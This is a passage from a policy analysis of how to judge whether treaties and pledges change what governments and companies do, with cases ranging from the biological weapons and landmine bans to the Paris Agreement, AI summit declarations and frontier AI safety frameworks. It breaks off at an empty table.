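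That baseline may be too late. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and Nixon endorsed the British draft when he announced the US renunciation. If the prospect of a treaty made that decision easier, some of the convention's effect came before anyone signed it. The convention also made it harder for a later president to reverse the decision.

The Soviet Union had much more to give up, but after signing the convention it greatly expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have exposed it earlier.

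A scorecard would list one of these two states as compliant and the other as non-compliant, yet the convention may have changed little in either at the time. A single figure for the depth of the ban would also be misleading, because it would average a commitment that required almost nothing of one member with one that would have required another to give up a major weapons programme. The analyst has to estimate B for each member, and in 1972 Western governments could not have done this for the Soviet Union.

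### Whether cheap bans hold when states want the weapon

Supporters of early bans argue that a ban can become more valuable later. Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* recounts that in 1969 Nixon hoped an agreement on the seabed would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". Governments can agree on a ban much more easily while no armed service, company or budget depends on the weapon. If the weapon later becomes attractive, the ban may make governments hesitate.

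An invented example shows why the compliance record is weak evidence about this argument. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a state comes to want a banned weapon. Over 30 years, the chance that it will want the weapon at some point is about 45 per cent. If the ban holds in half of those cases, it has a 23 per cent chance of preventing the state from acquiring the weapon, which is a substantial benefit from a promise that required no sacrifice when it was made. The state would keep the promise in about 77 per cent of cases, but in seven out of ten of those it would never have wanted the weapon. To learn whether such bans work, an analyst has to look at the cases where states later wanted what they had given up.

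In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel landmines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left it. They announced their decisions in 2025, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of its war with Russia, although Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. In March 2025 Lithuania also became the first state to leave the convention on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. The other four had never joined that convention.

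The landmine ban required a sacrifice from Finland, which joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a case study from Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), attributes Finland's later reversal mainly to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine. Political changes in Finland and the United States also contributed, as did Finland's population and economy. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland now plans to buy a million mines for €100 million.

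These withdrawals suggest that a ban may not hold when a state feels seriously threatened, but they do not show that the ban had no effect. Finland stayed in the treaty for three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it now has to replace the mines it destroyed. Zaghloul expects production to begin in 2028, whereas The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026) gives 2028 as the date by which Finland should have finished restocking. On either schedule, the treaty's effect will outlast Finland's membership. States that left also face continuing political pressure. Perttula (2026), in *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*, describes a campaign to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases, with letters to the UN Secretary-General, EU officials and foreign ministers.

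Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. The ban may be restraining it, but its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, so it may have less use for mines. Most of the roughly 160 remaining members face no comparable threat, so their continued membership doesn't show whether the ban restrains them.

Landmines are also unusually easy to take up again. They are cheap, armies have long experience with them, and commanders saw in the war in Ukraine how useful they could be. A state that wanted missiles on the seabed would need years of research and a reason to prefer them to submarines. A ban may therefore work better against weapons that nobody has developed, because it can discourage the first investment. But a government may still invest secretly, as the Soviet Union did in biological weapons.

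### The US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) covers this commitment in one sentence, which doesn't define its terms or provide a way to check compliance.

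The United States gave up almost nothing. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, a White House official had already called keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions "a long-stated U.S. policy". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he presents the statement as a basic principle the two governments could build on.

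China's side is harder to judge. Two months before the Lima statement, China did not sign a declaration in Seoul that called for human control over nuclear weapons use (Fortune, 2024), so the statement changed its public position. But Chinese diplomats had already signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, and there is no public evidence that China had planned anything else, so it may have given up only the option of keeping its position vague. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), the former US official Joe Wang had predicted that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit".

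The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* cites experts who fear that false or corrupted data in AI systems could lead to hasty launch decisions. Under the statement, a president who ordered a strike because of a false AI warning would still be in control. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9. The United States voted against it, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that China abstained. Neither government was willing to support the broader demand, though these votes do not show that either opposes human control of launch decisions.

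The statement might still matter if a government later wanted automatic launch, for instance because faster missiles left its leaders only minutes to respond. Officials who opposed the change could cite the promise, and the other government could protest.

The principle has already outlasted the administration that negotiated it. Sullivan said he had no assurance that Donald Trump would carry it forward. But in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The new agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. The earlier statement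 may have made the new one easier to reach, or both governments may have had to give up as little for the second promise as for the first.

Other states could see Finland leave the landmine treaty, because it had to give formal notice and its purchase of mines is public. A change to the software in a nuclear command system would be much harder to see. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* describes low trust and hard verification problems as obstacles to a shared US-Chinese position on autonomy in these systems. A government that came to want automatic launch could secretly abandon the Lima statement and still appear to comply fully.

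## Looking for effects of pledges that compliance rates miss

A pledge that requires nothing new when a government makes it can still change what the government does later. Suppose a state would have emitted 88 units without a pledge and promises to emit no more than 90. The promise has no depth, because the state would have met it anyway. But if officials discover cheap cuts while drafting it, and those cuts bring emissions down to 80, the pledge has reduced emissions by 8 units.

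Defenders of pledge-and-review suggest that pledges may have several effects that compliance rates miss. Governments may learn from preparing a pledge, and critics and courts may then hold them to it. Governments may also find it awkward to abandon a pledge, and later rounds may require more of them. Early action may make later action cheaper for everyone.

### Plans and data

To write an NDC, officials need emissions figures, a forecast and some agreement between ministries. Dimitrov and colleagues suggest that poor countries may find energy projects worth doing for their own sake while preparing their plans. IDDRI cites France's National Low-Carbon Strategy as an example of a government carrying out the Paris Agreement through national policy.

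France created the strategy through an August 2015 law, four months before governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Its upcoming role as host of the Paris conference may have influenced the law, but the strategy was not a product of France's NDC.

European cooperation on acid rain provides better evidence that shared data can change a government's mind. Raustiala recounts Marc Levy's finding that Germany came to favour stricter rules after joint scientific work showed that pollution from abroad was harming Germany too. But the monitoring programme behind much of this work began before the 1979 air pollution convention, so governments could have had the data without promising anything.

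Reporting duties can also expose problems early. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report each year how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they produce and trade. In 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine reported their own non-compliance. A committee worked with them on plans to fix it, and by 1998 all five were moving towards full compliance. A scorecard for 1995 would have shown only five failures. However, the Global Environment Facility, an international fund helping these countries pay for the transition, withheld money for new projects until the committee approved their plans. Raustiala considers that decision critical, and the Paris review has no similar penalty.

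### Critics at home and in court

Levy called the politics of the acid rain agreements "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that display the betting at racecourses, because the agreements showed publicly which governments had accepted a standard and which had not. Britain suffered little damage from foreign acid rain and never signed the Helsinki Protocol, but British campaigners used the protocol's target to attack their government's policy. This may help explain the 6-point cut in British sulphur emissions that Helm and Sprinz's experts credited to the regime, a cut that no compliance rate would show.

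Raustiala thinks this works only where governments are open and responsive to the public. A possible exception is the Helsinki Declaration of 1975, a non-binding East–West statement that included human rights. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* calls it one of the most successful human rights instruments, because its regular review conferences gave activists something to organise around and drew attention to abuses in the Soviet bloc. The declaration's contribution is hard to isolate because so much else was changing in the bloc.

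Campaigners can also go to court. *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* counts about 2,300 climate lawsuits and credits the agreement with encouraging them outside the United States. Judges seldom apply the agreement directly. In a case brought by the town of Grande-Synthe, France's highest administrative court held that the agreement has no direct effect but that judges must take it into account when they interpret French law. A Brussels court used the agreement to help define Belgium's duty of care to its citizens, and found that the country's climate policy violated their human rights. IDDRI notes that whether claimants can rely on an NDC itself varies by country.

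The best-known case, brought by the Urgenda foundation, is weaker evidence for the effect of Paris than it seems. A Dutch court first ordered the government to make deeper emissions cuts in June 2015, six months before the Paris Agreement was adopted, so similar lawsuits might have spread without the agreement. To credit a pledge with the result of a case, an analyst would need reason to think the judges would have decided differently without the pledge.

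The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion limited governments' discretion over the content of their NDCs, which gives claimants a new argument. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that this content is relevant to whether a party complies, so a government could meet its target and still be in breach because the target was too easy. The United States and Kuwait had argued that nobody could review an NDC's content, according to Just Security, but the opinion was unanimous, which had happened only four times before. Governments still have discretion over how they cut emissions, as United Nations University's *Delivering Climate Justice* points out.

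National courts will probably matter most in applying the opinion. Bansard expects the opinion to guide them, but a case between states is unlikely. When *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* appeared, only the Netherlands had accepted the International Court's jurisdiction under the climate convention's optional clause.

The opinion had no visible effect on the 2035 targets China announced two months later, which its existing policies are expected to meet. Officials had probably settled the targets before the Court ruled, so the next round of NDCs will be a better test of the opinion's influence.

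### How voters respond to a pledge

A pledge might also change what voters will accept. Tingley and Tomz (2020), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked US adults to imagine that their government had either refused to join the Paris Agreement or joined and pledged to cut emissions. Respondents then chose between a 25 per cent cut costing households $32 a month, a 10 per cent cut costing $10, and no action.

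| Share preferring | No pledge | 10% pledge | 25% pledge | 30% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cut to no action | 64% | 76% | 78% | 69% |
| 10% cut to no action | 74% | 84% | 75% | 71% |
| 25% cut to 10% cut | 36% | 28% | 65% | 57% |

A pledge of 25 per cent raised support for the larger cut from a minority to a majority. It still did so when the researchers doubled the cost to $64 a month, but not at $128. Among Republicans, support for the larger cut over the smaller one rose from 24 to 50 per cent.

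The easy pledge, to cut 10 per cent, made people more willing to act at all but less willing to choose the larger cut. Such a pledge could protect a modest policy from repeal and make a stronger one harder to pass.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of a real pledge. The comparison group read that the government had publicly refused to pledge, which is different from saying nothing. People in the pledge groups also read, beside each option, whether it would honour or violate the promise, which is a clearer reminder than most voters get.

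Tingley and Tomz studied broken pledges in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022). All 2,884 respondents read that the United States had pledged a 25 per cent cut. Some then read that it had kept the promise, some that it had cut 5 per cent, and some that it had done nothing. Half of each group also read that many foreign countries had said the United States should be ashamed.

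| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, the government's approval was only 9 points lower when it delivered a fifth of the promised cut than when it kept its word. The difference rose to about 30 points if other countries criticised it only when it fell short. Criticism of the 5 per cent cut lowered approval by 22 points, but by only 8 if the government apologised and promised to do better.

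Every respondent read about a pledge, so the low approval for doing nothing may reflect dislike of inaction rather than of a broken promise. Tingley and Tomz also acknowledge that many people might never hear the foreign criticism. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that 57 per cent of the experts surveyed expected such criticism to affect their own country's climate policy substantially.

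### When non-binding pledges ask for more

Fear of breaking a promise can lead governments to promise less, so they might promise more if the legal form were weaker. Raustiala describes two examples from *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, a 1998 volume edited by Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff.

Countries around the North Sea made both binding and non-binding commitments to reduce marine pollution. The non-binding ones were much more ambitious and set clear percentage cuts for major pollutants. Regular reviews, often involving senior politicians, tracked the results. The commitments proved fairly effective, and governments later made some of them binding.

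The second example concerns nitrogen oxides. The Sofia Protocol set a binding freeze on emissions, and a smaller group of governments also made a non-binding promise to cut theirs by 30 per cent. Case studies suggest that this stricter target led to regulation that probably would not have happened otherwise. Raustiala admits that this conclusion depends heavily on judgements about what governments would have done without the target.

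He argues that governments build a large margin of error into binding rules because they worry about compliance. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, also found that ambitious rules are easier to agree in non-binding form, but they attribute this mainly to flexibility about who takes part and which sectors are covered. If they are right, some of the apparent success may be a selection effect, because the keenest governments can form their own group and might have cut more anyway.

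### Whether later rounds ask for more

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for an agreement that starts shallow and becomes deep, because its members kept tightening the rules as scientific and technical panels reported new findings. But it also restricted trade with non-members and helped poorer members pay, so its history does not show that repeated rounds alone are enough.

The Paris Agreement offers limited evidence. Fourteen of the emitters that Dafnomilis and colleagues assessed had targets for both 2030 and 2035. Existing policies put five clearly on track for 2030 and three for 2035. Australia, Ethiopia and Morocco moved from "on track" to a less certain or worse position, which suggests that their 2035 pledges are more demanding. China moved the other way, and the other ten stayed in the same category. Some of the change may reflect the later date, because governments have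 had less time to adopt policies for 2035.

A rule that pledges must keep rising can also encourage governments to start with low ones, as participants in one laboratory experiment did. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the main challenge for the Paris Agreement is to raise NDCs fast enough while keeping compliance high.

### Commitments that are hard to undo

A public promise may make it harder for a government to change course. The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, announced in 2017, took effect only in November 2020, and the country rejoined a few months later. *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* notes that the expected wave of other withdrawals never came. By early 2019, governors of 16 US states had formed an alliance to continue climate action. But the US pledge did not prevent the repeal of major federal climate policies in 2025.

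International rules on oil tankers suggest that physical changes last better than promises about conduct. An average tanker could once discharge about 400 tons of oil per voyage by pumping oily ballast water overboard. Limits on these discharges largely failed, but compliance with the later requirement for separate ballast tanks was close to 100 per cent. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell attributed the difference to the design of the rules, because both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period.

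The equipment rule was more expensive than the discharge limits, which the industry preferred. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the cost of separate tanks at $5 million per ship plus $1,500 per voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner, but careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Few owners would have installed the tanks without a rule, so the rule probably had a large effect.

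Inspectors could easily check for the tanks, but ports rarely used their power to detain ships without them. Raustiala gives more credit to shipbuilders and to classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships. Owners could not get the necessary insurance without the right certificate, and they could not realistically remove the tanks once they were installed.

This favours self-set pledges that end in something visible and lasting. A government can abandon a promise to lower emissions in any year, but it cannot easily reopen a coal power station it has demolished. The tanker rule is only partly comparable to a pledge, because it was binding and governments accepted it largely to avoid a US proposal for even more expensive double hulls.

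### Paris and the fall in projected warming

Supporters of the Paris Agreement often point to the fall in projected warming since 2015. In 2021, UNEP projected 2.7°C of warming if governments met their pledges. *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, for example, calls this progress compared with the 4 or 5°C expected in "business-as-usual" scenarios.

The comparison assumes that governments keep promises they have not yet carried out. In UNEP's 2026 figures, warming reaches 2.8°C under existing policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their pledges in full. From a starting point of 4.5°C, projected warming falls by 1.9°C in total, of which 0.2°C depends on new action. The other 1.7°C reflects everything that has already changed, including policies, prices and forecasting methods.

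The starting point matters even more. Scenarios that reach 4 or 5°C typically assume heavy coal use and may never have been realistic forecasts. If the world was heading for 3.5°C in 2015 instead of 4.5°C, the fall to 2.8°C under existing policies is 0.7°C instead of 1.7°C.

Cheaper technology could explain much of whatever fall remains. An analyst could separate its contribution by running the same climate and energy model with old and new policies and with old and new technology costs. The results below are invented.

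| | 2015 technology costs | Current technology costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 policies | 3.5°C | 3.1°C |
| Current policies | 3.2°C | 2.8°C |

Here cheaper technology lowers projected warming by 0.4°C and new policies lower it by 0.3°C. Governments would have adopted some of those policies anyway, so not all of the 0.3°C is an effect of Paris. Some of the 0.4°C may also be due to Paris. If pledges led governments to buy more solar panels, and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as a result, part of the cost reduction is an indirect effect of the pledges.

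The strongest argument that easy pledges can matter is that one country's early purchases can lower costs for states that promised nothing. But the timing makes it hard to credit the Paris Agreement with most of this benefit. Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar power in 2000, and panels had become much cheaper before the agreement was adopted in 2015. China has been adding wind and solar capacity much faster than its 2035 target requires, so that target cannot explain the pace. IDDRI reports that some financial institutions have changed their stated aims to match the agreement but have yet to show that they are acting on them.

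The Paris Agreement may have contributed to the fall in projected warming, but these comparisons do not show how much. Crediting it with the whole fall would repeat the mistake of measuring a treaty against the situation at signing.

### What would count as evidence of an indirect effect

Suppose a government pledges that a public institute will test frontier AI models before release, something the institute already does. Two years later, parliament gives the institute legal power to demand access to the models. The pledge changed nothing at first, but it may have helped bring about the new law.

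An analyst would start by comparing the dates of the law and the pledge. If ministers had drafted the law before anyone discussed a pledge, the pledge did not prompt the draft, though it may have helped the law pass. If officials first proposed the law while preparing the pledge, the effect began before the government published the pledge. A law that came soon after the pledge could also be a response to something else, such as a serious accident.

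Documents can help distinguish these explanations. A speech that mentions the pledge is weak evidence, because politicians cite any commitment that supports their case. It would be much stronger evidence if the finance ministry had rejected the law in a memo before the pledge, then accepted it in a later memo because of the pledge. The analyst should also look for evidence against the pledge's influence, such as private records of the decision that never mention it.

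The analyst would then compare similar states. If six out of ten governments with a testing pledge passed such a law, and four out of ten without one did too, the pledge would seem to account for at most two of the six laws. That estimate could be too high if governments already inclined to pass the law were more likely to pledge (a selection effect), and too low if the pledges also influenced governments that had not made one.

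When every state has pledged, an analyst can compare policies within the same state. If the government acted on testing and also strengthened its rules on the security of AI models, which its pledge did not cover, growing concern about AI might explain both changes. If it acted only on testing, and its internal documents give the pledge as the reason, the case for an indirect effect is much stronger.

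## What AI pledges so far have added to existing plans

No government has yet filed a national AI pledge in a public registry, but governments have signed declarations at four AI summits, and companies have made more specific promises alongside them. Analysts can compare many of these promises with the institutions, budgets and practices that already existed.

### What governments promised at the summits

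At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU resolved to develop policies on frontier AI risks, while "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) contains no targets or deadlines, so it is hard to see how a government could break it.

A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went slightly further. In *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), they planned to invest in public capacity for testing AI models, "depending on their circumstances". The only item with a date was a plan for Britain's AI Safety Institute to be ready to test models due for release in 2024. Britain had already launched the institute, which grew out of a taskforce it had been funding since the spring.

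According to the UK government, the United States, Japan and Singapore had also launched institutes by the Seoul summit in May 2024. Bletchley may be part of the reason, although the United States announced its institute on the first day of that summit, before the group issued its plan. In Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU declared support for "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand such bodies (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). A country that already had an institute could satisfy this declaration by keeping it open. An analyst who credits the new institutes to Bletchley cannot also credit them to Seoul.

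The Seoul summit did add to existing plans. Leaders stated an ambition to build an international network of institutes, and the United States convened one six months later. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also hoped to develop proposals, before the next summit, on when the risks of frontier AI become severe. A reviewer could check whether those proposals appeared on time, but governments that promised only an "ambition" would not have broken their word if they produced nothing.

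That next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a declaration that the United States and Britain declined to sign. Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that some policymakers saw Paris as the start of a shift from governance to commerce.

Both governments signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries and two international organisations as endorsers. Under each of the summit's seven themes, the endorsers "take note of" or recognise voluntary initiatives, such as a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. A government could endorse it and comply fully without doing anything, which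 may help explain why so many did endorse it.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails", none of which yet specifies an action or a deadline. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

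The same announcement lists domestic measures that Britain could later present as pledges, including a cyber security bill and £500 million from the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services. If Britain pledged under the Compact to spend that £500 million, it could keep the pledge without spending more than it had already planned.

The timing of a law could also mislead an analyst. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. If Britain passes such a law in 2028, ministers may present it as a result of the Compact, even though they might have passed one sooner without it.

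The table suggests how governments could turn the guardrails into testable pledges. The pledges are invented.

| Guardrail | A pledge that a reviewer could test | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | From January 2028, no developer may release a frontier model until a public institute has tested whether its operators can shut it down | Tests that developers already allow voluntarily |
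| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Developers must report serious incidents within 48 hours | Reporting deadlines in existing laws |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Outside evaluators get four weeks with every frontier model before release | The access evaluators had in the year before the pledge |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | None as worded, because governments would first have to say what they will do | – |

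The comparison matters most for incident reporting, where laws already set deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York's gives them 72 hours, and that both states shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A US pledge to report incidents within 15 days would change nothing for a developer that California's law already covers. A 48-hour limit would be stricter than both states' ordinary deadlines.

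Specific pledges will be harder to agree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, describes US reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Britain could win more signatures by keeping the guardrails vague, but reviewers would then have little to test.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores,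 and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average there as 17 per cent in their summary but 22.9 per cent in their results. The difference is due to Palantir, which has no points for weight security in the summary but full marks in the detailed tables.

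A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could protect its model weights well, keep the details secret for good reason and still score zero.

Some of the high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that produced either. The other half averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues point out that they had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

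The original version, which seven companies signed in July 2023, also required little of some signatories. It covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so a company that released nothing more powerful had no obligations under it.

The study has no baseline, so it cannot show what the pledges changed. The researchers used an automated search for relevant actions from the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. A company that satisfied 20 indicators when it signed and 25 at the end of 2024 would score 83 per cent, but the pledge could account for at most 5 of its 25 points. Wang and colleagues recognise this gap and recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they did.

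Differences between signatories seem partly due to a selection effect. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

At least one of the measured actions was new. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. The institute did not exist when the companies made their commitments in July 2023, so the agreements cannot be a relabeled version of an earlier practice. However, the creation of the institute may have done more to bring about the agreements than the companies' pledge did.

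### Safety frameworks before and after Seoul

The commitments made at the Seoul summit are easier to test because the sixteen companies each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework had to set out the thresholds at which risks would be intolerable and how the company would keep its models below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds.

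Other parts of the text repeated earlier promises. Its list of "current best practices" matches the eight White House commitments item by item, and nine of the 16 companies had already signed those.

Three companies had published frameworks before the summit. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), an OpenAI executive cited the framework the company had adopted the previous year. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the companies announced their commitments. The table adds later results from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that the non-profit AI evaluator METR maintains.

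| Status by December 2025 | Original signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published one after signing | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | 7 |
| Complied in part | IBM (summary of existing practices), Samsung (framework for AI on devices) | 2 |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 4 |

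By a simple count, compliance is 10 out of 16, or 63 per cent, but the pledge can account for at most the seven frameworks that companies published after signing.

The timing suggests that the commitments do account for some of the published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in March 2025, a month after the deadline, including those of Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments later. A December 2025 update still counted twelve. If the companies had been acting independently of the deadline, some would probably have published their first framework after it.

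Companies may instead have written their frameworks to prepare for regulation. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act two months before the Seoul summit, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. But if that date had been the main reason for publishing, more frameworks should have appeared between March and August 2025. The Act also doesn't explain Mistral's conduct well. Mistral is French and signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act, yet the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from the company in June 2026.

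Companies could also have been copying one another. METR had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and a company that saw Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish theirs might have followed even without a pledge. Copying would explain why frameworks spread, but not why they stopped spreading after the deadline.

Companies that never signed offer a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine leading developers, seven of which had signed. Five of those seven had published a framework, while the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not. But Alibaba and DeepSeek are both Chinese, and Z.ai, the only Chinese signatory in the group, had not published one either. The difference may reflect China's regulatory environment more than the pledge.

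The table could also understate what the summits achieved. Before Bletchley, the British government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. This may have influenced the frameworks that companies published before Seoul. If so, some of those frameworks should not be counted as something companies would have done without the summits.

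### How the frameworks changed

Companies can weaken their frameworks after publishing them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach a danger threshold. Some of these promises now depend on what competitors do.

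These revisions may comply with the Seoul text, which allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high, even if competitors do, but each company sets its own risk thresholds. A company that wants to release a risky model can therefore raise a threshold instead of breaking its promise.

Trackers can miss such changes. The Future of Life Institute's entry for the Seoul commitments describes Anthropic's framework as published and substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey response. That description can be accurate even if the framework now requires less restraint. The institute's expert panel graded the frameworks separately and gave none higher than a B minus. The institute also found that some frameworks lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

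Later revisions may have resulted more from law than from the pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU legal deadlines approached. Attributing every improvement since 2024 to the Seoul pledge would credit it with the effects of these laws too.

In New Delhi, companies also promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their AI systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultural contexts. At least the promise about data covered something some companies already did. Anthropic had been publishing such data since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Nolan quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that risks such as loss of control were discussed urgently in the corridors but left out of the official outcome.

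### What carries over from companies to states

The Seoul commitments probably changed what several companies published, but that is far from evidence that any of them delayed or withheld a model because of the pledge. The White House scores count old practices along with new ones, and often cannot be used to tell what companies did to secure model weights. Government declarations have mostly restated existing work or set no specific requirements, and the network of institutes is the clearest addition.

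Companies' results may overstate what similar pledges would achieve among states. A company can write and publish a framework within months, while a government may need new legislation or money. Companies also made their promises under threat of regulation, which no higher authority can impose on states. The White House commitments were meant to apply until regulations on the same issues came into force, so a company that ignored them risked encouraging stricter rules.

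States could achieve more in other respects. Anthropic could revise its framework five times in a few months because it needed nobody else's consent. A government that writes its pledge into law usually needs a parliamentary vote to weaken it. A law can also bind companies that made no voluntary pledge and those that signed at Seoul but published nothing.

A government's AI pledge also depends largely on what companies do, so a reviewer has to check separately whether the pledge changed the government's actions and whether it changed developers' actions. If the United States passed a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, the law would be a new federal policy, but Anthropic and OpenAI could comply with documents they had already published.

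## Using changes of policy as a test: government AI safety since 2025

Most governments that signed the early AI summit declarations already wanted to do what they promised, so their conduct at the time could not show whether the promises restrained them. A later change of priorities can provide better evidence. If a government stops wanting a policy and drops it, the commitment probably did little more than record what the government wanted earlier. If the government keeps the policy, either something is holding it to the policy or the policy still suits its new priorities.

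Suppose a government pledges to spend £10 million a year on testing AI models, which it would have spent anyway, and its successor would rather spend £4 million. If spending drops to £4 million, the pledge has no effect on the successor. If spending stays at £10 million, the pledge may account for as much as £6 million of it. But if the successor also wants to spend £10 million, steady spending is not evidence of restraint. The analyst therefore needs evidence of what the new government wants besides its decision to keep or drop the policy.

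| | Policy survives | Policy ends |
|---|---|---|
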